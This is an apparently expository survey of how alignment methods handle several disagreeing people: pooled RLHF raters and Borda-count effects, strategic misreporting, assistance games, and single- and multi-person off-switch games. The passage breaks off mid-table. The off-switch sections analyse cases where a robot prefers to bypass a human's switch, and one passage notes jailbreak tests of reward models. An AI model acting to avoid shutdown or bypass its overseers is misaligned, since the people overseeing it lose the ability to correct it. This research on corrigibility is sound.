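The theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs, so it wouldn't cover two physicians who disagree about how likely ibuprofen is to strain the patient's kidneys. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports a similar limit in formal models with several principals, where no single objective can satisfy every principal at once.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function captures even one person's values, since people change their minds and find some options impossible to compare. They still think it is relatively clear what it means to assist one person, but far less clear what it means to assist several people whose values conflict. They note that researchers designed reinforcement learning from human feedback for a single human, yet developers almost always apply it to feedback from many.

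Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each AI system with standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role, such as the role of an assistant. People may disagree about these standards too, but they argue that a few rules are easier to agree on than a ranking of all outcomes, that designers can sometimes ask what people would agree to, and that each party can use its own standards where an AI barely affects anyone else. They concede that disagreement remains dangerous where one party's AI does substantial harm to others.

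If the negotiation succeeds, reward modeling could follow it, with raters judging whether each output meets the agreed standard. This is the most favorable situation for using the one-person method as a component, because the agreement provides the single set of intentions it needs. But the raters still have to interpret the standard, and the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues interpreted theirs differently from one another even after joint training.

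### Testing the step from one to many

Leike and colleagues propose checking a reward model against feedback it has not seen. A developer could do this separately for each person by training one model on the whole pool's feedback and another only on, say, the strict psychiatrist's, then comparing how well each predicts her remaining verdicts. The developer should repeat the comparison with more and more data. If the pooled model catches up with the individual one for every person, the method extends to that pool. If the gap stops shrinking, more feedback from the same people won't close it.

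If two people disagree on a share d of cases, a pooled model that gives one verdict per case can match at most 1 − d/2 of their verdicts. At HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate, with two physicians on every case, the limit is about 89%. Some of the 11% it can't match would be slips by the physicians, and having each physician judge the same cases twice would show how much.

Recursive reward modeling needs its own test. Researchers could train one chain of agents with the same person at every level and another in which a second person takes over halfway. Both people would then judge a sample of the final outputs slowly and without AI help. If the second chain satisfies the second person as well as a chain she had trained entirely herself would, it doesn't matter who trained the helpers. Otherwise, she has unknowingly inherited some of the first person's standards.

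## Learning from pooled raters: how one reward model settles their disagreements

The 2018 reward modeling proposal covers one user, but companies that train chatbots this way buy comparisons from many raters and fit a single reward model to all of them. The model gives each output one number. When raters disagree about which of two outputs is better, the fitting procedure acts as an aggregation rule, turning their disagreement into a gap between the two outputs' numbers.

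### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players that could not see their task's score. The feedback came instead from contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence task description and watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two. For each pair, they said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

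The paper assumes "a human overseer who can express preferences" between clips. For each comparison, its database stores the two clips and the choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the researchers left out pairs that a contractor could not compare. The database has no field for the contractor's name, so the stored choices look as if one person had made them all.

The reward model then has to explain the choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) is the score of output A, then:

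P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this sum over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ [μ(A) × log P(A preferred) + μ(B) × log P(B preferred)]

Here μ(A) is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the data contain only one pair and raters chose A 60% of the time, the best fit gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, which predicts the same 60%.

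As with the random oracle in debate, one clip can have the same reward lead over another whether all the raters waver between them or the pool holds firm but opposing views. Christiano and colleagues had something like wavering in mind. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is obviously better.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", human feedback did about as well on most of the Atari games as the same number of simulated answers based on the real score, or slightly worse. The paper lists "inconsistency between different contractors" as one of three possible causes of the shortfall. The real score could settle such differences in a game, but there is no such score for a reply about ibuprofen.

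### How often raters disagree

Two people who choose at random between two outputs agree half the time, so 50% is the floor for the figures that follow.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together.

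Two papers from 2022 gave similar or lower figures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, reported that its raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed more often, 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement.

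Experts judging recent models do not agree much more. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

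An agreement rate gives little information about how a pool is divided. InstructGPT's 72.6% would result if every comparison split the raters about 84 to 16, or if the raters were unanimous on 45% of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The 2026 paper treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' choices. That is right if the experts were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. But if every pair split them 83 to 17, a model that always gave the majority's answer would match 83% of individual verdicts.

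Raters disagree partly because they are asked to weigh several things at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% and 66.5% respectively. Separate ratings don't determine how to trade helpfulness against safety, so the developer has to set that trade-off during training.

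### A voting rule inside the fit

A rater's identity affects the choice, but the reward model never receives it as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such missing influence hidden context, which also includes the instructions a rater was following and the day of the week. They proved that when hidden context affects the choices, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their Borda count.

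The Borda count is a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. This is equivalent to scoring each candidate by their average share of the vote in head-to-head contests against the others.

The fit follows this rule because, at the best fit, each output's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. If they didn't, a small change to the output's score would improve the fit. A higher score raises an output's predicted wins against every rival, so the output with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give any output any score.

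Suppose a large pool of physicians compares three replies to the woman with the sore knee. Reply A names the usual dose with a warning, B asks which tablets she takes, and C sends her to a pharmacist. Sixty percent of the physicians prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% don't want the assistant to name doses, and they prefer B to C and C to A.

| Comparison | Physicians who prefer the first reply | What the fitted scores predict |
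| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's win total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4. The predictions in the last column add up to the same totals. With A's score set to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's about −1.24, so B comes first. The reward model predicts that 58% of physicians prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

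Reply A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and voting theory, lists the failure to choose such winners among the known violations that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

The model cannot reproduce the percentages in the middle column. To give A a 60% chance against both rivals, it would have to give B and C equal scores, which would predict an even split between them, although every physician prefers B to C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the pooled choices of people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow it. So the one-person guarantee does not carry over even to the pool's own judgment, because the fitted scores do not match the pool's preferences.

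One could still defend B. No physician ranks it last, and its average rank is 1.6, compared with 1.8 for A. A company that wants the reply with the fewest strong opponents might well pick it. That would be a reason to adopt the Borda count openly, but it would not explain why the result should depend on reply C, which no physician ranks first.

### Whoever picks the comparisons

Without reply C, the physicians compare only A and B, and A wins by 0.41. If C is included and is compared equally often with A and with B, A ranks first only when more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. The physicians' opinions are the same in every case, so whoever chooses which outputs to compare influences whose judgment prevails.

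Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two equally large groups have opposite favourites, and a third response is neither group's favourite. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the other two. The researchers work mainly with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but say that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

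Shirali and colleagues also tested 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as the outputs and grouping respondents by party leaning. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking on 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option on 136. Survey answers are not chatbot replies, and the researchers had to estimate how strongly each group preferred each option. Still, the result suggests that the effect is not limited to odd examples.

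Real training doesn't sample every pair equally. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues sent contractors the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. In chatbot training, the model generates the options, and it changes as the data come in. Suppose the clinic's developer first collects 1,000 comparisons for each of the three pairs of replies. Training then favours B, and the model soon stops producing C. All later comparisons are between A and B, and A wins 60% of them. A overtakes B after more than 1,000 of these later comparisons, provided the old data stay in the pool and carry the same weight.

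The number of raters per comparison matters too, because developers often keep only the majority verdict on each pair. If three randomly chosen physicians vote on every pair, a majority prefers A to B 64.8% of the time. The win totals are then 1.30 for A and 1.35 for B, so B still wins. With five physicians per pair, the totals are 1.37 and 1.32, and A wins. A manager who goes from three raters to five to improve quality would also change which reply the assistant learns.

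Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The 60% could make A win by claiming to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C. If the 40% also claimed to prefer C to B, C would win with 1.4, even though every physician thinks it is worse than B. Paid raters seldom know enough about the other options or the other raters to try this, but users who coordinate their ratings of a public chatbot might.

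### Why more comparisons do not settle it

A comparison records which output someone prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but hurts the students who need the money much more.

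Suppose 80% of the users prefer a reply without the grant by 1 point each, and 20% prefer a reply with it by 10 points. On average, the reply with the grant is better by 1.2 points. If the 20% preferred it by only 1 point, the reply without it would be better by 0.6. The users' choices would split 80 to 20 in both cases, so no algorithm could tell the cases apart from those choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, a method that doesn't see the hidden context sometimes gets the order of the averages wrong.

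Shirali and colleagues show that noise in people's choices doesn't help identify the response that is better on average when the data are anonymous, even though people choose more consistently when they care more. In one of their examples, 90% of people rate the second of two responses half a point higher than the first and choose it 62% of the time. The other 10% find it offensive, rate it 10.5 points lower, and practically never choose it. Overall, people choose the second response 56% of the time, yet the first is better on average by 0.6 points.

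In another population, everyone favours the second response by about a quarter of a point. They also choose it 56% of the time, and for them it is better on average. A million more comparisons would measure the 56% more precisely but would not show which population gave the answers. Shirali and colleagues found that knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person is enough for a partial correction.

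Averaging raters' preferences has risks too. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a few raters who care enormously about an unreasonable demand would pull the average their way. The Borda count limits their influence, but that protection leaves the poorer students worse off.

### What training does with a small lead

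The reward model's scores still contain a trace of the minority, because a divided pool produces a smaller lead than a united one. Training then removes most of that trace. In the standard formulation, the trained model's chance of giving an output is proportional to:

(chance under the starting model) × e^(score / β)

The constant β sets how strongly the developer keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two replies, and 60% of raters prefer the first.

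| β | Reply that 60% prefer | Reply that 40% prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 1, the model happens to reproduce the raters' split. With β at 0.1, it almost never gives the reply that the 40% prefer. An engineer choosing β is probably thinking about text quality, and may not realise that β also determines how often the model gives the reply the minority prefers.

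Trained reward models often don't capture how narrowly raters favour a reply. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of comparisons between chatbot replies, MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After setting aside pairs on which the raters had at most slight preferences, they found disagreement on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A reward model should give the two replies in such a pair nearly equal scores, but the models favoured one about as decisively as when the raters agreed.

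One reward model learned to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores on a five-point scale. The scores it gave the two replies in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when the raters agreed, and still by 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite replies.

One reason is that majority voting on each pair hides how close the vote was. But Zhang and colleagues also trained models on every individual vote, and these models still treated divided pairs much like pairs on which raters agreed. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

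When raters judge by different criteria, pooling their comparisons can also weaken one of the criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful replies. A model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Each rater had followed clear instructions, but the pooled data didn't record which instructions.

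### How much of it is error

Developers can reasonably defend pooling their raters if most disagreement comes from mistakes, because averaging removes it and the pooled reward model comes close to what everyone would say without those mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the model ranks outputs by their average value if hidden context only adds noise to the value of each output and that noise is independent and identically distributed across outputs.

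Careless mistakes may often meet that condition, but lasting disagreements between raters usually don't. A physician who objects to naming doses marks down every reply that names one, so the "noise" in the ratings of those replies is correlated.

The summarisation study seems to support the defence. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every comparison has one right answer and everyone errs independently, researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, and the raters about 82%. A majority of three raters should then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed.

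But the same arithmetic holds if nobody makes any mistakes and 82% of people prefer one summary. A vote of three then reflects the more common preference, and agreement rises by the same amount. The 95% agreement after discussion is better evidence that the researchers had been overlooking things, though colleagues who discuss a summary may also come to share a taste.

To find out why raters disagreed, three of Zhang and colleagues read 50 disputed pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and classified the causes, often giving a pair more than one. Errors in the replies, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Differences over length contributed in 38% and 44%, and unclear requests in 20% and 22%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes.

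That conclusion needs some care, because the three classifiers agreed with each other only moderately, and setting aside pairs with slight preferences probably removed many slips. A follow-up question could resolve an unclear request, so disagreement over one isn't a clash of values. Whether a reply should have 50 words or 350 is a matter of taste that a user can settle in one sentence. Disagreements over safety and over how to refuse a request are harder to settle that way. They played a part in 16% and 20% of the MultiPref pairs, respectively, and in none of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

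In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants judged whether AI replies to questions about subjects such as religion, language and work were acceptable. Each of the 107 questions had three replies, and three participants judged all three. On 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two replies, so a procedure that keeps only one would discard a reply that most of its judges accepted.

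The 79% figure can't show that the extra replies reflect distinct and coherent points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more majority-approved replies. The written explanations are better evidence. On whether to use Malay in a private company, for example, one discarded reply had won support for explaining the tension between national identity and business practice. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the study shows what a single winner would leave out but not how a chatbot would change.

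Pooling can work fairly well even when raters really do differ. Shirali and colleagues simulated three kinds of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a reward model on their anonymous choices. The model ranked pairs of replies as the average user would 89.6% of the time. Training on labels that all three kinds of user agreed on raised this to 93.9%. These results may not carry over to harder disagreements, because length is an easy preference for a model to learn and no simulated user found a reply offensive.

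Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled opinion on the questions they answer and construct one on the spot from cues in the wording. On this view, their answers are neither mistaken reports of a true preference nor expressions of a minority's values, so they don't fit either side of the argument well.

In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency skews ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, but it probably would not move the average that far. A company that removes inconsistent raters has to decide how much inconsistency is too much, and that decision can change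 many of the majority verdicts.

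## Assistance games: what changes when the robot serves several people

In an assistance game, the person who reveals a preference is also affected by what the machine does in response. A rater who scores replies for a reward model, by contrast, gets the same pay whatever the score, and the assistant usually helps someone else.

### One reward, and only one player who knows it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the standard game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from people's behaviour what they want. The cooperative version has two players, a human H and a robot:

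1. Chance fixes θ, the parameters of H's reward. H knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. Both receive the same payoff, which is H's reward given θ.

The robot aims to satisfy H's tastes without adopting them. If H wants coffee in the morning, the robot aims to get H coffee, not to get some for itself.

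In one of their examples, H first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples. If H thinks only of the first round, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. With the best pair of strategies, H makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, although this would be optimal for her own round alone only when θ is exactly 0.5.

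H gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so no rule has to require either. Both incentives come from the third step, the shared payoff, which requires a single H. Because the players want the same thing, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can also simplify the mathematics by replacing them with one imaginary coordinator who plans for both. Two people with different rewards would want different plans. The 2016 paper mentions a group of humans with competing objectives only in passing, as an interesting extension.

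### Why people may misreport what they want

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) replaces H with several principals. The robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person, while each person maximises their own. The designer picks the combination, so the aggregation rule is explicit. Because the robot's objective now differs from each person's, the game is no longer fully cooperative.

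Suppose two colleagues share the office supplies and tell the robot their θ. Ann's is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.9. If both are honest, the robot makes 90 paperclips, which gives Ann 36, Ben 81 and the pair 117. If Ann claims that paperclips are worthless to her, the robot calculates that 50 of each is best. Ann then gets 50 instead of 36, Ben gets 50 instead of 81, and the total falls to 100.

Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard. It implies that when people care little about the demonstration itself, any rule that nobody can exploit must limit the robot to two outcomes, let one person choose, or choose at random among such rules. A better formula for combining rewards would therefore not remove the problem.

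Some common learning methods are easy to exploit. One trains the robot to match the average of everybody's demonstrations. Suppose one of two people wants a household robot to spend 60% of its time in the kitchen, and the other demonstrates 20%. If the first person honestly demonstrates 60%, the robot will spend 40% of its time there, but they can get the 60% they want by demonstrating 100%.

Whether a person benefits from exaggerating depends on what the other people want. In a simulation on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues looked for one person's best demonstration with each of two partners. The honest demonstration was best when the partner wanted much the same things, but a misleading one was better when the partner cared only about a feature of the grid that the first person was indifferent to.

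In a 2020 sequel with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours, partly by sending extreme messages. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender.

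### What a false preference costs

In the first paper's bandit game, lying also reduces the liar's own earnings. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms. Each person knows what every arm pays them, and each person's payoffs across the arms add up to 1. People take turns pulling arms and keep what they earn. The robot sees which arms they pull but not what they earn. In one version, it counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and then pulls the winning arm once for everybody.

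To mislead the robot, a person has to pull an arm that gives them a lower reward. Suppose someone's best arm gives 0.6, the next best gives 0.4, and everyone takes seven turns. Hiding their favourite requires at least four false pulls, which lose them at least 0.8 in total. The robot's one pull can't give them more than 0.6, so lying leaves them worse off whatever the others do. In general, honesty is the best strategy if each person takes more than 2C/ε turns, where C is the highest reward the best arm can give and ε is the smallest gap between the best arm and the next. In this example, 2C/ε is six, so seven turns are enough.

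The result depends heavily on the robot pulling only once, but people usually want a robot because it will do far more work than they do. If it pulls 1,000 times, a successful lie could be worth up to 600, and by the same arithmetic each person would need more than 6,000 honest-looking turns to make lying not worthwhile. Near-ties between arms also require many human turns. If the best arm yields 0.5 and the next 0.49, the formula requires 100 human turns for each pull by the robot.

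A smaller penalty for lying still discourages it. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties settled at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and of the other two, one votes for the second option and one for the third. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for the second option, it wins, which is worth 0.4. But if each voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, the honest vote is worth 0.83 and the dishonest one 0.8. The sequel shows that this change reduces the share of possible preferences that can make lying worthwhile from a third to a ninth.

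The robot also can't learn enough from honest behavior alone. Suppose three arms give one person 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle arm has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person ever pulls it when acting on their own preference. A robot serving one perfectly rational person can learn all it needs from a few pulls, but with two people its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each person use an arm only once, so that they work down their list and reveal a full ranking. Even then, in the worst case, the best possible total exceeds the robot's by a factor that may grow roughly with the square root of the number of arms.

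The totals rest on the assumption that everyone's payoffs add up to 1. This makes one person's 0.1 equal to another's by definition, a comparison that Harsanyi's axioms left open. It would give someone who hardly cares about the outcomes as much influence as someone whose health depends on them.

Ratings lack a safeguard that demonstrations can have, which is that people give something up when they misrepresent what they want. The clinic's physicians don't take ibuprofen on the assistant's advice, so a false score doesn't hurt them unless someone catches it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that one strategic rater can make the results of existing methods almost arbitrarily worse, and that, without extra assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to misreport must fall short of the best policy by a constant amount. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals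 the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that nobody can exploit. This rule works like the random ballot in the 2023 debate proof.

### More weight for whoever predicted better

People who share a robot may also disagree about facts, but Harsanyi's theorem assumes they agree. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what replaces his fixed weights when they don't.

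In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet. No fixed weights on their utilities can produce it.

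A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a policy has this property only if, at every step, the robot maximises the sum over all principals of:

starting weight × probability the principal gave to what the robot has since observed × the principal's expected utility

The last factor also uses that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the robot has seen. If the principals have the same beliefs about the world, the middle factor is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

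Suppose two principals start with equal weights, one gives an event a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and it happens. Multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If the event happens again, they become about 0.99 and 0.01. In the cake example, the robot gives one person the whole cake once that person's weight exceeds two-thirds, so a single observation is enough. A principal who gave an event a probability of zero permanently loses all influence if it happens.

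The better forecaster's wishes count for more, including on matters unrelated to the forecast. Irving and Askell wanted to give accurate judges more weight because their verdicts would be better, whereas here the extra weight is the winnings from a bet. Suppose the clinic chain's policy team and a group representing patients jointly own the assistant. The team gives a 90% chance to a regulator's complaint within a year, the patients' group gives 10%, and the complaint arrives. From then on, the team's wishes count nine times as much, even on how long replies should be. The patients' group loses influence, although patients need the assistant as much as they did before.

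People might accept such a contract in advance, since each side expects to win its bets. Afterwards, the loser has good reason to want a new agreement. Critch and Russell say that these contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Their model leaves out any control the principals keep over the system after building it.

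The bet is also fair only if nobody holds back information. Critch and Russell call it critical that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If a company keeps a million records of past conversations to itself, it will forecast better than its users, and the rule will gradually transfer influence to it. The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights, so the principals have to bargain over them. Critch mainly wanted to make such bargains attractive, so that nations might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

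### The off switch with one person

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that maximises the reward of a human, H, has a reason to let H switch it off. The robot has an action in mind. It can act without consulting H, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot waits, H either allows the action or switches it off.

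Suppose the action is worth +2 to H with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2, and only H knows which. If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If it waits, H allows the action when it is worth +2 and blocks it when it is worth −4, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if H is rational, and is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the action is good or bad.

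The argument holds only if H's decision carries information about the payoff. If something pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by waiting. A fallible H falls between this case and a perfectly reliable H. In the paper's model of mistakes, the chance that H allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable H. If β is 1, H almost always blocks the bad action and waiting is worth about 1.40. If β is 4, H allows the good action 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, and waiting is worth only 0.78, so the robot slightly prefers to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

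### The off switch with two people

The 2016 paper suggests that H could stand for the whole human race but leaves the effect of a second human to future work. The following constructed example has the same totals as the one-person case:

| | Probability | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good case | 0.8 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Bad case | 0.2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |

The robot maximises the total, and only person 2 holds the switch. She loses 1 in either case, so she always blocks the action. Waiting is worth 0 and acting is still worth 0.8, so the robot prefers to bypass her. The total has not changed and person 2 is perfectly rational, but the robot no longer has an incentive to defer, because her decision is the same in both cases and the robot learns nothing about the total from it.

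If person 1 held the switch, he would block only the bad case, and waiting would again be worth 1.6. If either of them could block the action, person 2 always would. A majority vote can also block the good case. Suppose three people get 4, −1 and −1 in the good case and −2, −1 and −1 in the bad one. The totals are the same as before, but two of the three lose in both cases, so they always vote to block.

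The switch can also fail by never being used. Suppose person 1 gets +1 in the good case and −5 in the bad one, and person 2 gets +1 in both. Person 2 always allows the action, so the switch doesn't protect person 1. Waiting and acting are both worth 0.8, so the robot has no reason to preserve the switch.

Payments between the two people could restore the incentive. In the first two-person example, suppose person 1 pays person 2 two points in the good case and person 2 pays person 1 one point in the bad case. Each then ends up with +1 in the good case and −2 in the bad case, so person 2 blocks only the bad case, and waiting is worth 1.6. The payments work because they give both people the same payoff. But they require everyone to agree on which case has occurred and what it is worth to each person, which a patient and a policy team disputing doses could hardly do.

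A designer could also require the robot to obey whoever holds the switch. That may be wise, but the robot would then defer because of the requirement instead of its uncertainty about H's reward, and the requirement can lower the total. It also leaves open who should hold the switch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. Applying that distinction to person 2 means deciding whether she has a right to stop the action, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

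### More robots before more people

Much recent research on these games still assumes one human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the original two-player game to about 10^400 possible values of the reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies one human and one robot. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on what it calls the most general variant of the off-switch game, in which a single human answers "on" or "off".

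*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) comes closer to modeling a pool of people, because the human's preference may change from round to round. The same mathematics could describe users who take turns, but not two people who want different things in the same round.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two robots but keeps one human, who follows a fixed strategy. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them sometimes became more inclined to ask for supervision as the human became less rational. The researchers call this counterintuitive, and it suggests that intuitions from the one-robot game are unreliable when there are more players.

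The closest thing to a practical test uses language models. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant with several principals as maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one task, the assistant had to choose which instructions to accept and then carry those out. For example, a chief executive might order it to stop developing a new model while an engineer asks it to continue.

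Conflict between users made nearly all the models less accurate at following instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3's only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Users also misreported by falsely claiming permission to see confidential data. Over ten rounds of requests, Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting such data fell from 99.7 to 91.1.

The benchmark fixes the weights in advance, so it measures whether a model follows a given ranking of people. Yang and colleagues leave weights that vary between people or tasks to future work. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power in an organisation, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

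## Proposals that state a rule for combining disagreeing people

Yang and colleagues gave each user a weight before they tested any model, but they did not say where the weights should come from. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual opinions into one decision.

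Developers who train on human feedback already use some rule for combining conflicting judgments, even if only by default. Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing one openly would give more people a say and make them more willing to accept the result. They also expect better answers to factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

The paper suggests two places to use a voting rule in training. A jury could rank several replies to each prompt, and the rule would merge their rankings into one for the reward model to learn from. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict people's ratings from facts about them, and the rule would combine the predicted ratings of a sample that represents everyone the system affects. The paper does not test either proposal.

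### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three physicians rank the replies from the earlier example. Reply A gives the usual dose with a warning, reply B asks which tablets the patient takes, and reply C sends her to a pharmacist.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician 1 | A | B | C |
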